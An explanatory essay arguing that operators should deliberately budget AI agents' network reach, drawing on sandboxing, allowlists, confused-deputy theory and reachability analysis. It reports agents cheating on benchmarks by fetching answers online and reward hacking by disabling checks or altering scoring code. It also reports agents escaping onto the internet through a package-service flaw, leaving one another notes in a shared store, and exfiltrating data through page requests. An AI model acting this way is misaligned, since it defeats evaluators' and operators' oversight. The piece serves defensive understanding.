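# Network reach as a capability to be budgeted for autonomous AI agents

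## How an AI agent connects to other computers

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or other software. Its network reach is the set of computers and services that it can contact or can cause another machine to contact. Agents need these connections for much of their useful work, such as fetching a code library, reading a web page or changing a record in a company database. Two agents built on the same model can therefore do very different things if one runs on an isolated machine and the other has internet access and a password for the payroll system.

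The term "agent" is used loosely. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems called agents differ widely in their autonomy and tools, and it adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, issued by agencies from five countries, places more emphasis on autonomy, meaning that the system plans, decides and acts by itself. The loop is the more useful idea for network reach because the agent has another chance to open a connection each time the loop repeats.

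### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to install a package, a bundle of code written by other people, such as a Python library for drawing charts. The description below mostly follows the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic documents that set-up in detail.

The request goes first to the language model, which usually runs in the vendor's data centre. A model takes in and produces text, and cannot open a connection itself. Here it produces a structured request to run a command such as `pip install matplotlib`.

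The software around the model, called the harness or runtime, carries out the model's tool requests. As Pirch and colleagues describe the cycle, the runtime sends the model a list of messages containing its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. If the model's reply includes a tool request, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the list and sends the list back. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit on steps. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changing this software while leaving the model unchanged. The harness and the machine it runs on also determine which connections are available, so a change of settings can widen or narrow an agent's reach without any change to the model.

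The command could run directly on the host, such as a developer's laptop, which also holds the developer's own files and keys. It is safer to run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent's code can touch. The lightest kind of sandbox uses features of the operating system to restrict a single running program. A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the system, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. Anthropic rates it as the strongest separation among the options it compares for Claude Code.

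Stronger separation tends to take more time. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container, 100 for a small virtual machine, and 6 for the paper's own lightweight sandbox. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a user would notice the difference.

An agent described as sandboxed may be only partly sandboxed. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands the agent runs, but its file tools and its connectors to outside services run directly on the host, according to Anthropic. A sandbox that limits only files or only the network is weak. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a compromised agent with open network access could send out the files it can read, while one with open file access could get out of the sandbox and gain network access. In the cloud version of Claude Code, each session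 gets a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the developer's code already on it.

The installer inside that machine identifies the package server by name, `pypi.org`. Networks deliver traffic to numeric addresses, so the name has to be looked up in a distributed directory called the domain name system. On an ordinary computer the operating system does the lookup, but when a proxy handles the traffic, the proxy often does it. A rule about names is only as reliable as the lookup, so Wang and Zheng's sandbox looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and restricts the program to the address it gets.

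Organisations give machines on their internal networks addresses from private ranges, which the public internet does not use. A machine in a company's data centre can often use these addresses to contact databases, build servers and other agents' machines there. Docker, which makes widely used container software, blocks private ranges by default in its sandboxes for coding agents, even under a policy that leaves the internet open. Cloud machines can usually also reach a metadata endpoint, an internal address from which they obtain their settings and often temporary credentials. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that potentially any software running on the machine can read this data.

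The installer's request, however, goes to the public internet through a proxy, a service that makes connections on behalf of another machine and can check or refuse them. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the proxy checks the destination against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and refuses everything else. The default list in a new environment includes the common package registries, so the request for `pypi.org` goes through. If the developer had set network access to "None", the installation would have failed. Checks of this kind may examine only the destination. Anthropic said in October 2025 that the filter in Claude Code's local sandbox restricts which domains a program may connect to but does not otherwise inspect the traffic.

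The computer at the other end of the connection is the package registry, a server that stores packages and sends them on request. The installer unpacks the file it receives, and the harness passes the installer's final message to the model as text. The model then writes its next command. This exchange is ordinary, but it brings code written by a third party into the sandbox. Wang and Zheng count package scripts among the code that an attacker may have influenced, and any such script runs with whatever reach the sandbox allows.

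An agent can use a public registry without identifying itself, but a private registry or a company's code store requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is making a request and what they may do. One way to limit the risk is to keep the credential out of the sandbox. Anthropic lets a developer store a key with the environment. A proxy adds the key to each matching request after the request has left the virtual machine, so the agent can use the service without holding the key.

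In this example, the agent can reach more than the domains on its allowlist, which a reader of the settings page might miss. A stored key generally gives the agent access to the key's host, even if the allowlist would otherwise block it. Traffic to GitHub and to connectors also bypasses the allowlist. Permitted services can in turn contact other systems, which extends the agent's reach further.

### Why agents have connections at all

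Installing software packages seems to be the most common reason an agent needs the internet. It was the most common use in tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. On security tasks, agents also consulted documentation and "cheat sheets" and queried a public database of factored numbers to solve cryptography problems. Human programmers use the internet in all of these ways too.

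Agents in daily use need broader access. The ones that Pirch and colleagues study work across their users' email, calendars, web services and other accounts, and some people let them control smart-home devices or trade stocks. Agents inside companies can have even deeper access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* opens by acknowledging that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there and has made its developers more productive.

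Vendors nonetheless tend to start from a restricted network. GitHub puts its Copilot coding agent behind a firewall by default, because code or other sensitive information could leak if the agent behaves unexpectedly or follows malicious instructions. Such instructions may be in a web page or file that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. The exceptions vendors allow are mostly for downloading software packages. The "Balanced" setting in Docker's sandboxes blocks everything except a basic list that includes package managers. In Anthropic's data analysis sandbox, members can turn off every group of permitted domains except package management.

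OpenAI handles the same need differently. According to its *Agent internet access*, the cloud coding agent Codex runs the developer's set-up script with full internet access, but by default the connection is off once the agent takes over, when the packages are already installed. A task may therefore need a connection for only part of its duration, and the agent itself may not need one.

### Why tests and training withhold them

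A test of an agent should measure whether it can solve a problem, but the internet often contains the solution. This happens with capture-the-flag exercises, which began as competitions for human hackers. The organisers hide a secret string of text, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable system or a set of files, and a competitor proves success by finding and submitting it. AI evaluators have adopted the format because a computer can score it instantly, but competitors often publish write-ups of their solutions. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes agents finding such write-ups during Cybench, a collection of past challenges. Across the 40 tasks that CAISI used, its reviewers confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and the older o3 once.

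Those numbers are small, and the models are now old. A second case shows more about connections. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests agents on repairing real bugs that the maintainers of public software had long since fixed. CAISI had left the internet on so that agents could install packages. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used that connection to get a newer version of the library and read how someone else had made the repair. A package manager was one of the ways it fetched newer code.

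Scale AI, another evaluator, found a larger effect on scores. It caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and NIST's *Background* reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked one site that hosts many benchmarks.

CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline and to allow package installation and a short list of domains in its security tests. NIST acknowledges that these limits have drawbacks, because some tasks need the internet and, for others, full access is the most realistic condition for measuring the most a model can do. During the same review, CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access. The benchmark's documentation was unclear on this point, so two scores could come from agents with quite different network access, and a reader could not easily have known.

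A related problem, reward hacking, arises in training. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a small example from NIST's tests, an OpenAI model had to repair a bug that made a built-in check fail, and it disabled the check instead. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that altered the scoring code or got hold of the stored answer. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) concludes that modern agents still often cheat, sometimes against explicit instructions.

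Many of these shortcuts need no network. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks where an agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the functions that judge it. An open network connection adds more shortcuts. If the agent can fetch the answer over the connection, doing so earns the same reward as working it out, and training will reinforce the fetching.

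### The proposal

AI companies treat the choice of model as a serious decision. Anthropic, for instance, decided against releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged that the model could do too much damage. The choice of an agent's connections can get less thought, and may depend on a product's default setting or whatever network the machine is on.

Under this proposal, operators would decide what an agent may contact as deliberately as they decide how capable a model to deploy. In the example above, the agent could contact one package registry until the installation finishes. An agent that reconciles invoices could contact the accounting system but no package registry.

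Others have already expressed parts of this idea. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents step by step, on low-risk tasks and with strictly controlled privileges. After an incident in which data left through a permitted domain, Anthropic's engineers came to think of an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning that permission to contact a service is permission to use every function it offers.

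"Budget" here means a limited allotment that somebody chose and somebody can review. It does not mean a number, because the field has no agreed unit for measuring reach. Counting permitted domains does not work, because one entry can cover far more than another. Anthropic's published default list for cloud sessions of Claude Code, for example, has one entry for the documentation site of the Go programming language and one entry that covers every address under `amazonaws.com`, where a large share of the world's businesses keep their data and run their software.

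## What counts as within an agent's reach

To limit an agent's reach, an operator has to work out which machines the agent can affect through the services on its allowlist and check whether the network behaves as everyone assumes.

### Direct and transitive reach

Suppose a company moves the coding agent from the earlier example to a stricter network. The agent can no longer contact the public package registry. Its only connection is to a package mirror, a server inside the company that keeps copies of public packages. When someone asks for a package that the mirror lacks, the mirror downloads it, so the mirror needs an internet connection of its own:

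agent → mirror → internet

Direct reach is what the agent's own machine can contact. D(x) is the set of things that x can contact directly. Here D(agent) = {mirror} and D(mirror) = {internet}, if we treat the whole internet as a single point. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder use "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly.

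To find everything further along the arrows, start with the direct set and keep adding whatever its members can contact:

C₁ = D(agent)

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ together with D(y) for every y in Cₖ

The set stops growing after a finite number of steps, and the result is the transitive closure, C(agent). In the example, C₁ = {mirror}, C₂ = {mirror, internet}, and C₃ = C₂. This agent therefore has only one direct connection, but its closure includes every public website.

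That overstates what the agent can do if the mirror works as designed. The mirror accepts a package's name and version, fetches the file from one registry and returns it, so the agent cannot use it to post on a forum or log in to a bank. The closure omits these limits because it is computed as if every service would forward any request to any destination it can contact.

Transitive reach is what the agent can affect through a service, and so it depends on how the service behaves. With a well-behaved mirror it amounts to the registry, where the agent's only effect is a download and perhaps a line in a log. If A(agent) stands for everything the agent can actually reach, directly or through others, then

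D(agent) ⊆ A(agent) ⊆ C(agent)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The right-hand part holds only if the graph has an arrow for every way in which one machine can affect another, and some of those ways are easy to leave out.

### Permission and authority

The same problem arises inside a single computer. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on building software from parts that do not trust each other, distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions are the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. Its authority is the set of effects it can cause, directly or through other programs. In Miller's example, a program called Bob has no permission to write to the file that lists a Unix computer's user accounts. Another program, Alice, has that permission and writes whatever text Bob asks for, so Bob has authority to write to the file. On a network,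 direct reach corresponds to permission and A(agent) corresponds to authority.

Miller also explains that authority can't simply be computed, because it depends on what every program in between will do, which is intractable to predict in general. One can compute limits on it instead. The easy limit uses only the arrows and, much like the closure, assumes that all the programs are hostile. An operator who relies on it will never approve an arrangement that would let Bob affect the file, but will also reject many arrangements that are fine. A tighter limit accounts for how some of the programs behave. In the mirror example, an operator who has good reason to trust the mirror's code can use the tighter limit and count only the registry, while one who has never looked at the code should count the internet.

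On Miller's account, checking permissions alone is unsafe because Bob may be able to reach the file through Alice even when no arrow connects him to it. A firewall rule that blocks an agent from the internet has the same weakness when the mirror is online.

What each point in the graph represents also matters. Miller treats read-only access to a file as full access to a different object, one that only returns information about the file. Similarly, reading from a company's code repository and writing to it can be separate points in a network graph, and an agent may have an arrow to only one of them.

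Arrows can also change. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, and whether O'Hara can change the list of who may change that list. Coding agents sometimes edit the files that define a company's cloud network. An agent that can add a destination to its own allowlist already has that destination within reach, even if the list is empty today.

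Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check after something goes wrong. Miller points out that "privilege" could mean either permission or authority, which differ enormously. Suppose an operator replaces an agent's ten permitted websites with a single connection to a proxy that will fetch any page. The agent now has one permission instead of ten, but its authority covers the whole web. For a reach budget, least authority seems the right reading of the principle.

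### The confused deputy

Alice knew she was writing on Bob's behalf, but an intermediary can also extend someone's reach without anyone intending it. The classic case is a "nearly true story" in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept its compiler in a system directory. Hardy and his colleagues wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use in a file there, so they gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

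The user had no authority over the billing file until the compiler got its licence. The compiler held authority from both the user and the company, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy notes that the code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when they added the licence. An agent's network reach can likewise grow while its own settings stay the same. If an administrator gives the mirror a password for a private code store, and the mirror will fetch from any location a user names, everyone who can contact the mirror may gain access to the store.

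Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by letting the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which in computer security are unforgeable references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it only capabilities the user already had. A mirror built this way would fetch from a private store only for a requester who supplied the key.

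Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted input not influence protected data. That is a demanding standard for AI agents, which are often deputies themselves. An agent may hold authority from its user, such as an email password, while reading text from a stranger's web page. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted data into the same context, the running text the model works from.

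### Intended and actual reach

An agent's intended reach is the set of services its operator believes it can contact. That belief may come from a diagram, a settings page or a colleague. The agent's actual reach is everything it can contact or affect, whether or not anybody knows about it.

Only the network and the services on it determine what an agent can reach. The configuration might list one mirror, and the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, might describe the agent as having no internet access. Even so, the network might have a route that an engineer opened for a test last year and forgot about.

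The prompt is the easiest of these to overrate. Pirch and colleagues describe the instruction files of current agents as suggestions, which text that the model reads later can override. Instructions do change what an agent does, and Miller's tighter limit takes account of behaviour, but that limit relies on programs the operator has reason to trust, and here the agent's own reach is in question. Pirch and colleagues treat the language model as completely untrusted for this purpose. It seems right for the definition to do the same and count everything an agent could contact, however unlikely the contact is. If the agent can send requests to a second agent, the second agent's good behaviour is also a weak reason to define the first agent's reach more narrowly.

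An agent's actual reach can differ from its intended reach in two ways. If the agent cannot reach a service it was meant to reach, it cannot do its job, and someone will probably complain soon. If it can reach a service it was not meant to reach, it still does its job, so no failure reveals the error. Saltzer and Schroeder use this asymmetry to argue for denying access by default. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut people out, which they notice, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let people in, which can go unnoticed because ordinary users do not look for improper paths.

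That last assumption is weaker for agents. An agent that cannot finish a task by the expected route may try others, and can try many quickly. The excess part of A therefore matters more for an agent than for an employee who uses the same few applications every day.

### What network analysis can compute

Network engineers have worked on a version of this problem for two decades. Sending a test message is a simple way to find out whether one machine can contact another, but it tests only one kind of message along the path in use at that moment. *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks* (Xie, Greenberg and colleagues, 2005) showed how to compute the answer from the configuration files of a network's routers, the devices that forward traffic, without sending any messages.

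Each link from router u to router v gets a label F(u,v), the set of packets that the link will carry. A packet is a small unit of data marked with its source and destination. Some links have filters that drop certain packets. Routing, the process by which routers work out where to send things, has a similar effect, since a router with no route to a destination will not forward packets there. Xie and colleagues therefore express routes as filters too. A packet gets along a path only if every link on the path will carry it, and it can get from i to j if at least one path works:

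R(i,j) = ⋃ over paths from i to j of ⋂ over links (u,v) on the path of F(u,v)

Here ⋂ keeps the packets common to all the links on a path, and ⋃ combines the results for all the paths. Because routes change as links fail and recover, the method gives an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound between two networks should be empty if a company must keep them apart, while the lower bound is used to check that staff can always contact a data centre.

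In an example from the paper, a company lets accounting machines in two sales offices contact a set of corporate servers and blocks all others. The operators then plan two backup links to make the network more reliable. Because the filters are on the old links, the new ones can let traffic bypass them. The analysis can find this problem before the links are installed.

Tools of this kind are now standard. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes queries that users run on one of them, Batfish. Batfish's tutorials use configurations of up to about 200,000 lines. One query checks whether certain packets can reach a certain place, and another compares the sets of places a packet can reach in two networks. An operator could use the second to find what a proposed change would add to an agent's direct reach. Amazon's cloud has a similar service, and AWS's *What is Reachability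 Analyzer?* says it can be used to check that a configuration matches the intended connectivity.

Such tools compute only direct reach, though, as the packet mirror example shows. The mirror receives the agent's request, ends that exchange and opens a new connection under its own address, so no packet from the agent gets to the internet. A tool that follows packets will correctly report that the agent cannot send any to the public internet. An operator could easily take that as the whole answer, but somebody still has to add the arrows for what each service does with a request.

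The computation also depends on how much of the configuration the tool can read. According to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, the tool handles firewall rules based on addresses, ports and protocols, but not rules based on lists of domains, which are the usual form of an agent's allowlist. A question on AWS re:Post, *why ping works but reachability analyzer does not for strongswan*, describes a connection that carried test traffic although the analyser could not confirm it. The connection ran through VPN software on one of the machines, and the cloud configuration did not include that software's settings.

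Devices may also fail to do what their configuration specifies. *Debugging the Data Plane with Anteater* (Mai, Khurshid and colleagues, 2011) points out that analysis of configuration files cannot find bugs in the router software that interprets them. The paper's tool instead reads the forwarding tables that the routers have built. On a university network with 178 routers and more than 70,000 machines, it found 23 confirmed bugs, including out-of-date access rules and a forwarding loop that had lasted over a month. This analysis is closer to the actual network, but it still covers only packet forwarding.

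An unknown flaw in a service is even harder for the analysis to catch, because the analysis starts from a description of what each component does, and that description leaves out the flaw. If the mirror has a bug that lets a user take control of it, the agent gains every connection the mirror has without any change to a configuration file. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got onto the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in a package service of this kind.

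The closure overstates the agent's reach while the mirror behaves as designed, but it is about right if the agent controls the mirror. An operator can record both the set the agent can affect if the services work and the set it can affect if they fail. The second set should include the machine that hosts the sandbox, since a flaw in the sandbox would add an arrow to that machine.

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) suggest comparing networks by how many unknown flaws an attacker would need, a metric they call k-zero day safety. In the mirror example, one flaw in the mirror could be enough, so k = 1. If a separate firewall let the mirror contact only the registry, the agent would need a second flaw to reach the rest of the internet, so k = 2. The metric leaves out how hard each flaw would be to find, so a large, complicated server and a small program that experts have checked line by line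 each add one to the count. This is a serious limitation when the attacker is a model that may be very good at finding flaws.

### Four hard cases

Operators sometimes let an agent read web pages but not fill in forms or log in, and call this read-only access. The website is still within the agent's direct reach, and the agent can send it information. Every request includes the address of the page the agent wants, and the server usually records it. If a site has 1,024 pages, the choice of one can convey 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A search query can contain a whole sentence. Pirch and colleagues warn that sensitive data can leave through channels that seem benign, and page requests are one such channel.

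Saltzer and Schroeder separate the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification. Read-only browsing mainly limits modification, and how well it does so depends on the website, since some sites change a record when a visitor opens a link. The definition therefore counts a read-only site as within an agent's reach, but as a narrower kind of point, as Miller's treatment of read-only files suggests, so an agent that can only read a forum has less reach than one that can post there.

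Suppose an agent reads web pages from a copy stored on a server inside the company. The server is within the agent's direct reach. The original websites are not, even indirectly, because no request travels to them and their owners cannot learn what the agent looked up. The people who wrote the pages can still influence the agent, for instance through prompt injection. That is a real danger, but it is separate from reach, which concerns what the agent can affect.

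The answer changes if the server fetches pages it lacks, because it then has an arrow to the internet, like the package mirror. Engineers use the word "cache" for both arrangements, so the word alone doesn't show which one is in place. In an intermediate case, the server never goes online, but an engineer reviews the failed requests every week and downloads the missing pages. The agent's requests then still lead to contact with outside sites, a few days late and through a person, so those sites belong in the agent's transitive reach.

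**Shared storage.** Two agents run in separate sandboxes with no connection between them, but both can read and write files on the same server. The first agent can leave a file that the second one reads and acts on. The arrows so far have shown only who can open a connection to whom. Because the server never contacts the second agent, the closure they give for the first agent contains only the server.

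The closure can therefore be too small as well as too large, and drawing arrows for influence fixes this. If the second agent reads the storage, the graph needs an arrow from the storage to that agent, even though the agent opens the connection. The first agent's transitive reach then includes the second agent and anything the second agent will contact on request. If the second agent has internet access, the first may have gained some internet access too.

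Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism advises designers to minimise what users share, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. The principle applies quite strongly to language models, which can treat any text they read as a request. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI left one another notes in a shared package store, using credentials the company had given them for downloading software.

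An agent with no network connection can ask an employee to download a web page and paste in the text. If the employee fetches whatever the agent asks for, the employee is in the position of Alice, and the websites are in the agent's transitive reach. The definition applies even though the intermediary is human, because the websites receive the same requests that a proxy would have sent.

Unlike a simple proxy, a person can consider whether a request makes sense. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives an opportunity for human judgement. An employee who refuses odd requests reduces the agent's reach, but the reduction is hard to measure and probably varies with the time of day. Pirch and colleagues note that people who must approve many requests get tired and tend to grant too much. An operator should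 be slow to count on careful review without a record of requests the reviewer has turned down.

The closure is a poor measure of reach through people. Nearly every agent talks to somebody, and people can contact almost anything, so the closure for nearly every agent is the whole world. The tighter limit, based on what the intermediary will actually do, still gives a usable answer. An employee whose job is to fetch public pages for the agent adds those pages to its reach. An employee who only reads the agent's weekly report adds much less, though still something if the report contains links and the employee clicks on them.

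## Whether reach is a capability, an affordance or a permission

Once an operator has worked out what an agent can reach, somebody has to decide whether to list it with the model's skills, as one of the agent's capabilities, or in a separate description of the agent's surroundings. Published AI safety frameworks have done both, and the choice affects who checks the agent's connections and when.

### The argument for recording reach

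A capability profile describes what an agent can do, and people consult it when they decide whether and how to run the agent. The argument for including reach, reconstructed here rather than taken from any one author, has four steps.

1. The harm an agent can do depends on the model and on its surroundings.
2. Changing the agent's connections changes which outcomes it can bring about, even if the model stays the same.
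3. A profile used for safety decisions should record whatever changes those outcomes.
4. So the profile should record reach.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that the likelihood and severity of an AI system operating outside anyone's control depend heavily on where and how people deploy it. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to start new machines or to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A customer service chatbot lacks those opportunities, however good the model behind it.

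We can test the claim about connections by comparing two copies of one model, one in a sandbox with no network and the other with a working browser. Both can write a short sorting program. The online copy can look up this morning's exchange rate, but the offline copy can only guess it. The offline copy can explain how to book a restaurant table, but only the online copy can book one.

A careful version of this test should give both copies the same written description of a browser, because such text can itself change what a system is able to do, as Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues explain in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The offline copy's page requests should fail. The two copies then differ only in their network access, and still only one of them can book the table.

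The weakest step is the requirement that a profile record everything that changes the outcomes. Taken literally, it would fill the profile with facts about the world, such as how careful the clerk who handles the agent's requests is on a given day. A more modest version would cover only factors that make a large difference and that the decision-maker can find out. Internet access clearly qualifies, but day-to-day changes in the clerk's care probably don't.

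Even then, the argument shows only that the profile should have an entry for reach, not that reach is a capability, because a profile can hold more than one kind of fact. A car insurer's file, for example, records the driver's accidents and also the size of the engine, which is a property of the car and not a driving skill.

### Capability, affordance and permission

The rival view is that capabilities belong to the model, while reach comes from the network around it. Capabilities come from training, which can take months, and they go wherever the weights go. An operator can often change the model's reach in minutes.

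Sharkey and colleagues offer the most detailed vocabulary for this view. They use "available affordances" for the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's surroundings give it, and internet access is their leading example. They then define three sets of possible behaviour:

- A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
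- Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Its reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

The sets nest inside one another:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

Opening a connection enlarges an agent's contextual and reachable sets of capabilities but leaves its absolute set unchanged. For example, the absolute set of a chatbot saved in cold storage includes conversation, but the chatbot can't converse until somebody loads it onto a running machine. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the reachable set with GPT-4, which might have failed to add two six-digit numbers but could have browsed to an online calculator.

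In these terms, the two copies have the same absolute capabilities but different contextual ones. This describes the experiment well and partly supports both sides, because the model has not changed but one copy can do more.

The absolute set allows for any affordances, though, including some that require very little of the model. A very weak model that can send a single message could start up a factory if somebody had wired the factory to respond to that message. Read literally, the definition makes starting factories one of the model's absolute capabilities. To measure the model alone in a useful way, a tester has to choose a standard set of tools, so the result again depends partly on the model's surroundings.

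Permission is a separate idea, although the 2023 framework places it under affordances. Sharkey and colleagues treat a rule that a system must ask a human before going online as one way to limit its affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, separates the two. It defines permissions as a system's authorisations to use its capabilities through the affordances available to it. This definition is looser than Miller's, which covers only the actions a program may perform directly.

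An agent that handles invoices may know how to fill in a payment form, which is a capability. It may have a connection to the bank's server, which is an affordance. Its operator may have authorised it to view balances but not to move money, which is a matter of permission. The agent can still move money through the connection if that limit is only a sentence in its instructions, but not if the bank's server enforces it.

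Actual reach fits best under "affordance", because it depends on what the network and its services allow, not on what anyone has approved. Permission can differ from both actual and intended reach. Suppose an operator knows that an agent's sandbox can contact the payroll server and has not yet closed the connection, but has told the agent not to use it. The server is within the agent's actual and intended reach, but the agent does not have permission to use it.

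### How published frameworks classify internet access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides an AI system's deployment environment into criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI deals with, such as power grids or banks. Access covers the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, including internet connectivity and outside tools. Permissions are authorisations for specific actions, such as running code, opening online accounts or communicating with other systems.

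Network reach falls partly on each side of that division. Internet connectivity counts as access, but communicating with other systems counts as something that needs permission. An allowlist entry seems to be both, because the person who adds it approves a destination and opens the connection in a single act.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) comes closest to calling reach a capability. Its framework, which helps organisations assess the risks of agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it can access. The listed capabilities include "Internet & Search Access". The framework classes an agent's tools and access controls as affordances, and searching the web with those tools as a capability.

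There are practical reasons to base rules on the actions an agent can take rather than on its tools. Several search tools do much the same job, while a single GitHub connector lets an agent both submit code and read other people's proposed changes. Separate rules for every tool would also soon be out of date. A list of actions lets an organisation put stricter controls on agents that can do more, and is easier for people without technical training to understand.

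The point about tools applies to permitted domains too. But Khoo and colleagues' categories have a similar problem, because one open internet connection can provide capabilities in several of them. "Internet & Search Access" covers only looking things up. The same connection could let an agent pay for goods, publish a statement on a company's behalf or send code to an outside server, which the list puts in other categories. An organisation that selected only the search category would miss most of what the connection allows.

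The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide that AI companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, uses both labels. Its safety chapter, which applies to providers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most advanced ones), lists the ability to use tools as a model capability and access to tools as a model affordance. In the two-copies test, both copies have the capability, but only the online copy has the affordance.

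The Act itself makes this distinction less clearly. Its criteria for deciding that a model poses systemic risk, given on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, include the tools the model can access. An annex to the Act lists those tools in the same item as benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidance on agents adds that a model's tool use can be decisive for the designation. Access to tools can thus help bring a model under the strictest rules for general-purpose models, whether that access is called a capability, an affordance or a permission.

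The word "reach" also appears in the Code, where a risk may grow with "model reach", meaning a model's spread through the European market rather than its network connections.

### Whether the label is a category mistake

A critic could object that reach is the wrong kind of thing to be a capability. Harding and Sharadin give a philosophical account of the term in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises as saying that a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system can try to book a table, but it makes no sense to say that it tries to do a network connection.

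On this account, whether an attempt would succeed still depends on where it happens, and the offline copy would fail to book a table every time. Claims about what people can do have the same ambiguity. Harding and Sharadin separate the generic claim that "Jian can hit a homerun" from the specific claim that Jian can hit one on the next pitch. They also mention a related distinction between narrow and wide abilities. A narrow ability is the skill alone, while a wide ability also includes the means and the opportunity, so Jian has only the narrow ability when there is no bat.

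The offline copy is in Jian's position. Anyone deciding whether it is safe to leave an agent running overnight needs to know its wide abilities, because they determine what could happen by morning.

The critic is still right about the wording. Even a wide ability is an ability to do something, such as book a table, and the connection is only part of what makes that possible. "Reach is a capability" is therefore a loose way of saying that an agent's reach partly determines what it can do. The four-step argument still holds after this correction because it requires only that somebody record the connection.

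### Whether reach can describe a model

One objection is that reach is a property of a deployment rather than of a model. The same model may run in thousands of places at once, each with its own network. A developer who writes a profile before release cannot know what connections customers will add, and a profile that listed them all would soon be out of date.

This seems correct for models, but operators run agents. An agent consists of a model, a harness and a set of connections, so its profile can include its reach. Sharkey and colleagues similarly took the AI system, rather than the model, as their unit of analysis. They include standing prompts and retrieval databases in the system because these can change what the model can do, but they leave affordances outside it.

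The speed at which reach can change does not separate it from capability as cleanly as the rival description suggests, because capabilities may change quickly too. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no skill at hacking might gain some if its prompt contained the documentation for hacking software. An operator can edit a prompt as quickly as a firewall rule. A capability profile that excluded fast-changing facts would therefore have to exclude the effects of prompts as well as reach.

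A profile of the model alone should also mention reach, as a condition of testing. If developers state the network access under which each result holds, they would avoid the confusion CAISI met in its coding tests, and an operator who gives an agent more access would know that the result may no longer apply.

Network connections can matter before a model has any customers. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only as an imperfect proxy for the affordances a system has. A model that browses the live internet during training may have more reach than a deployed chatbot with no tools.

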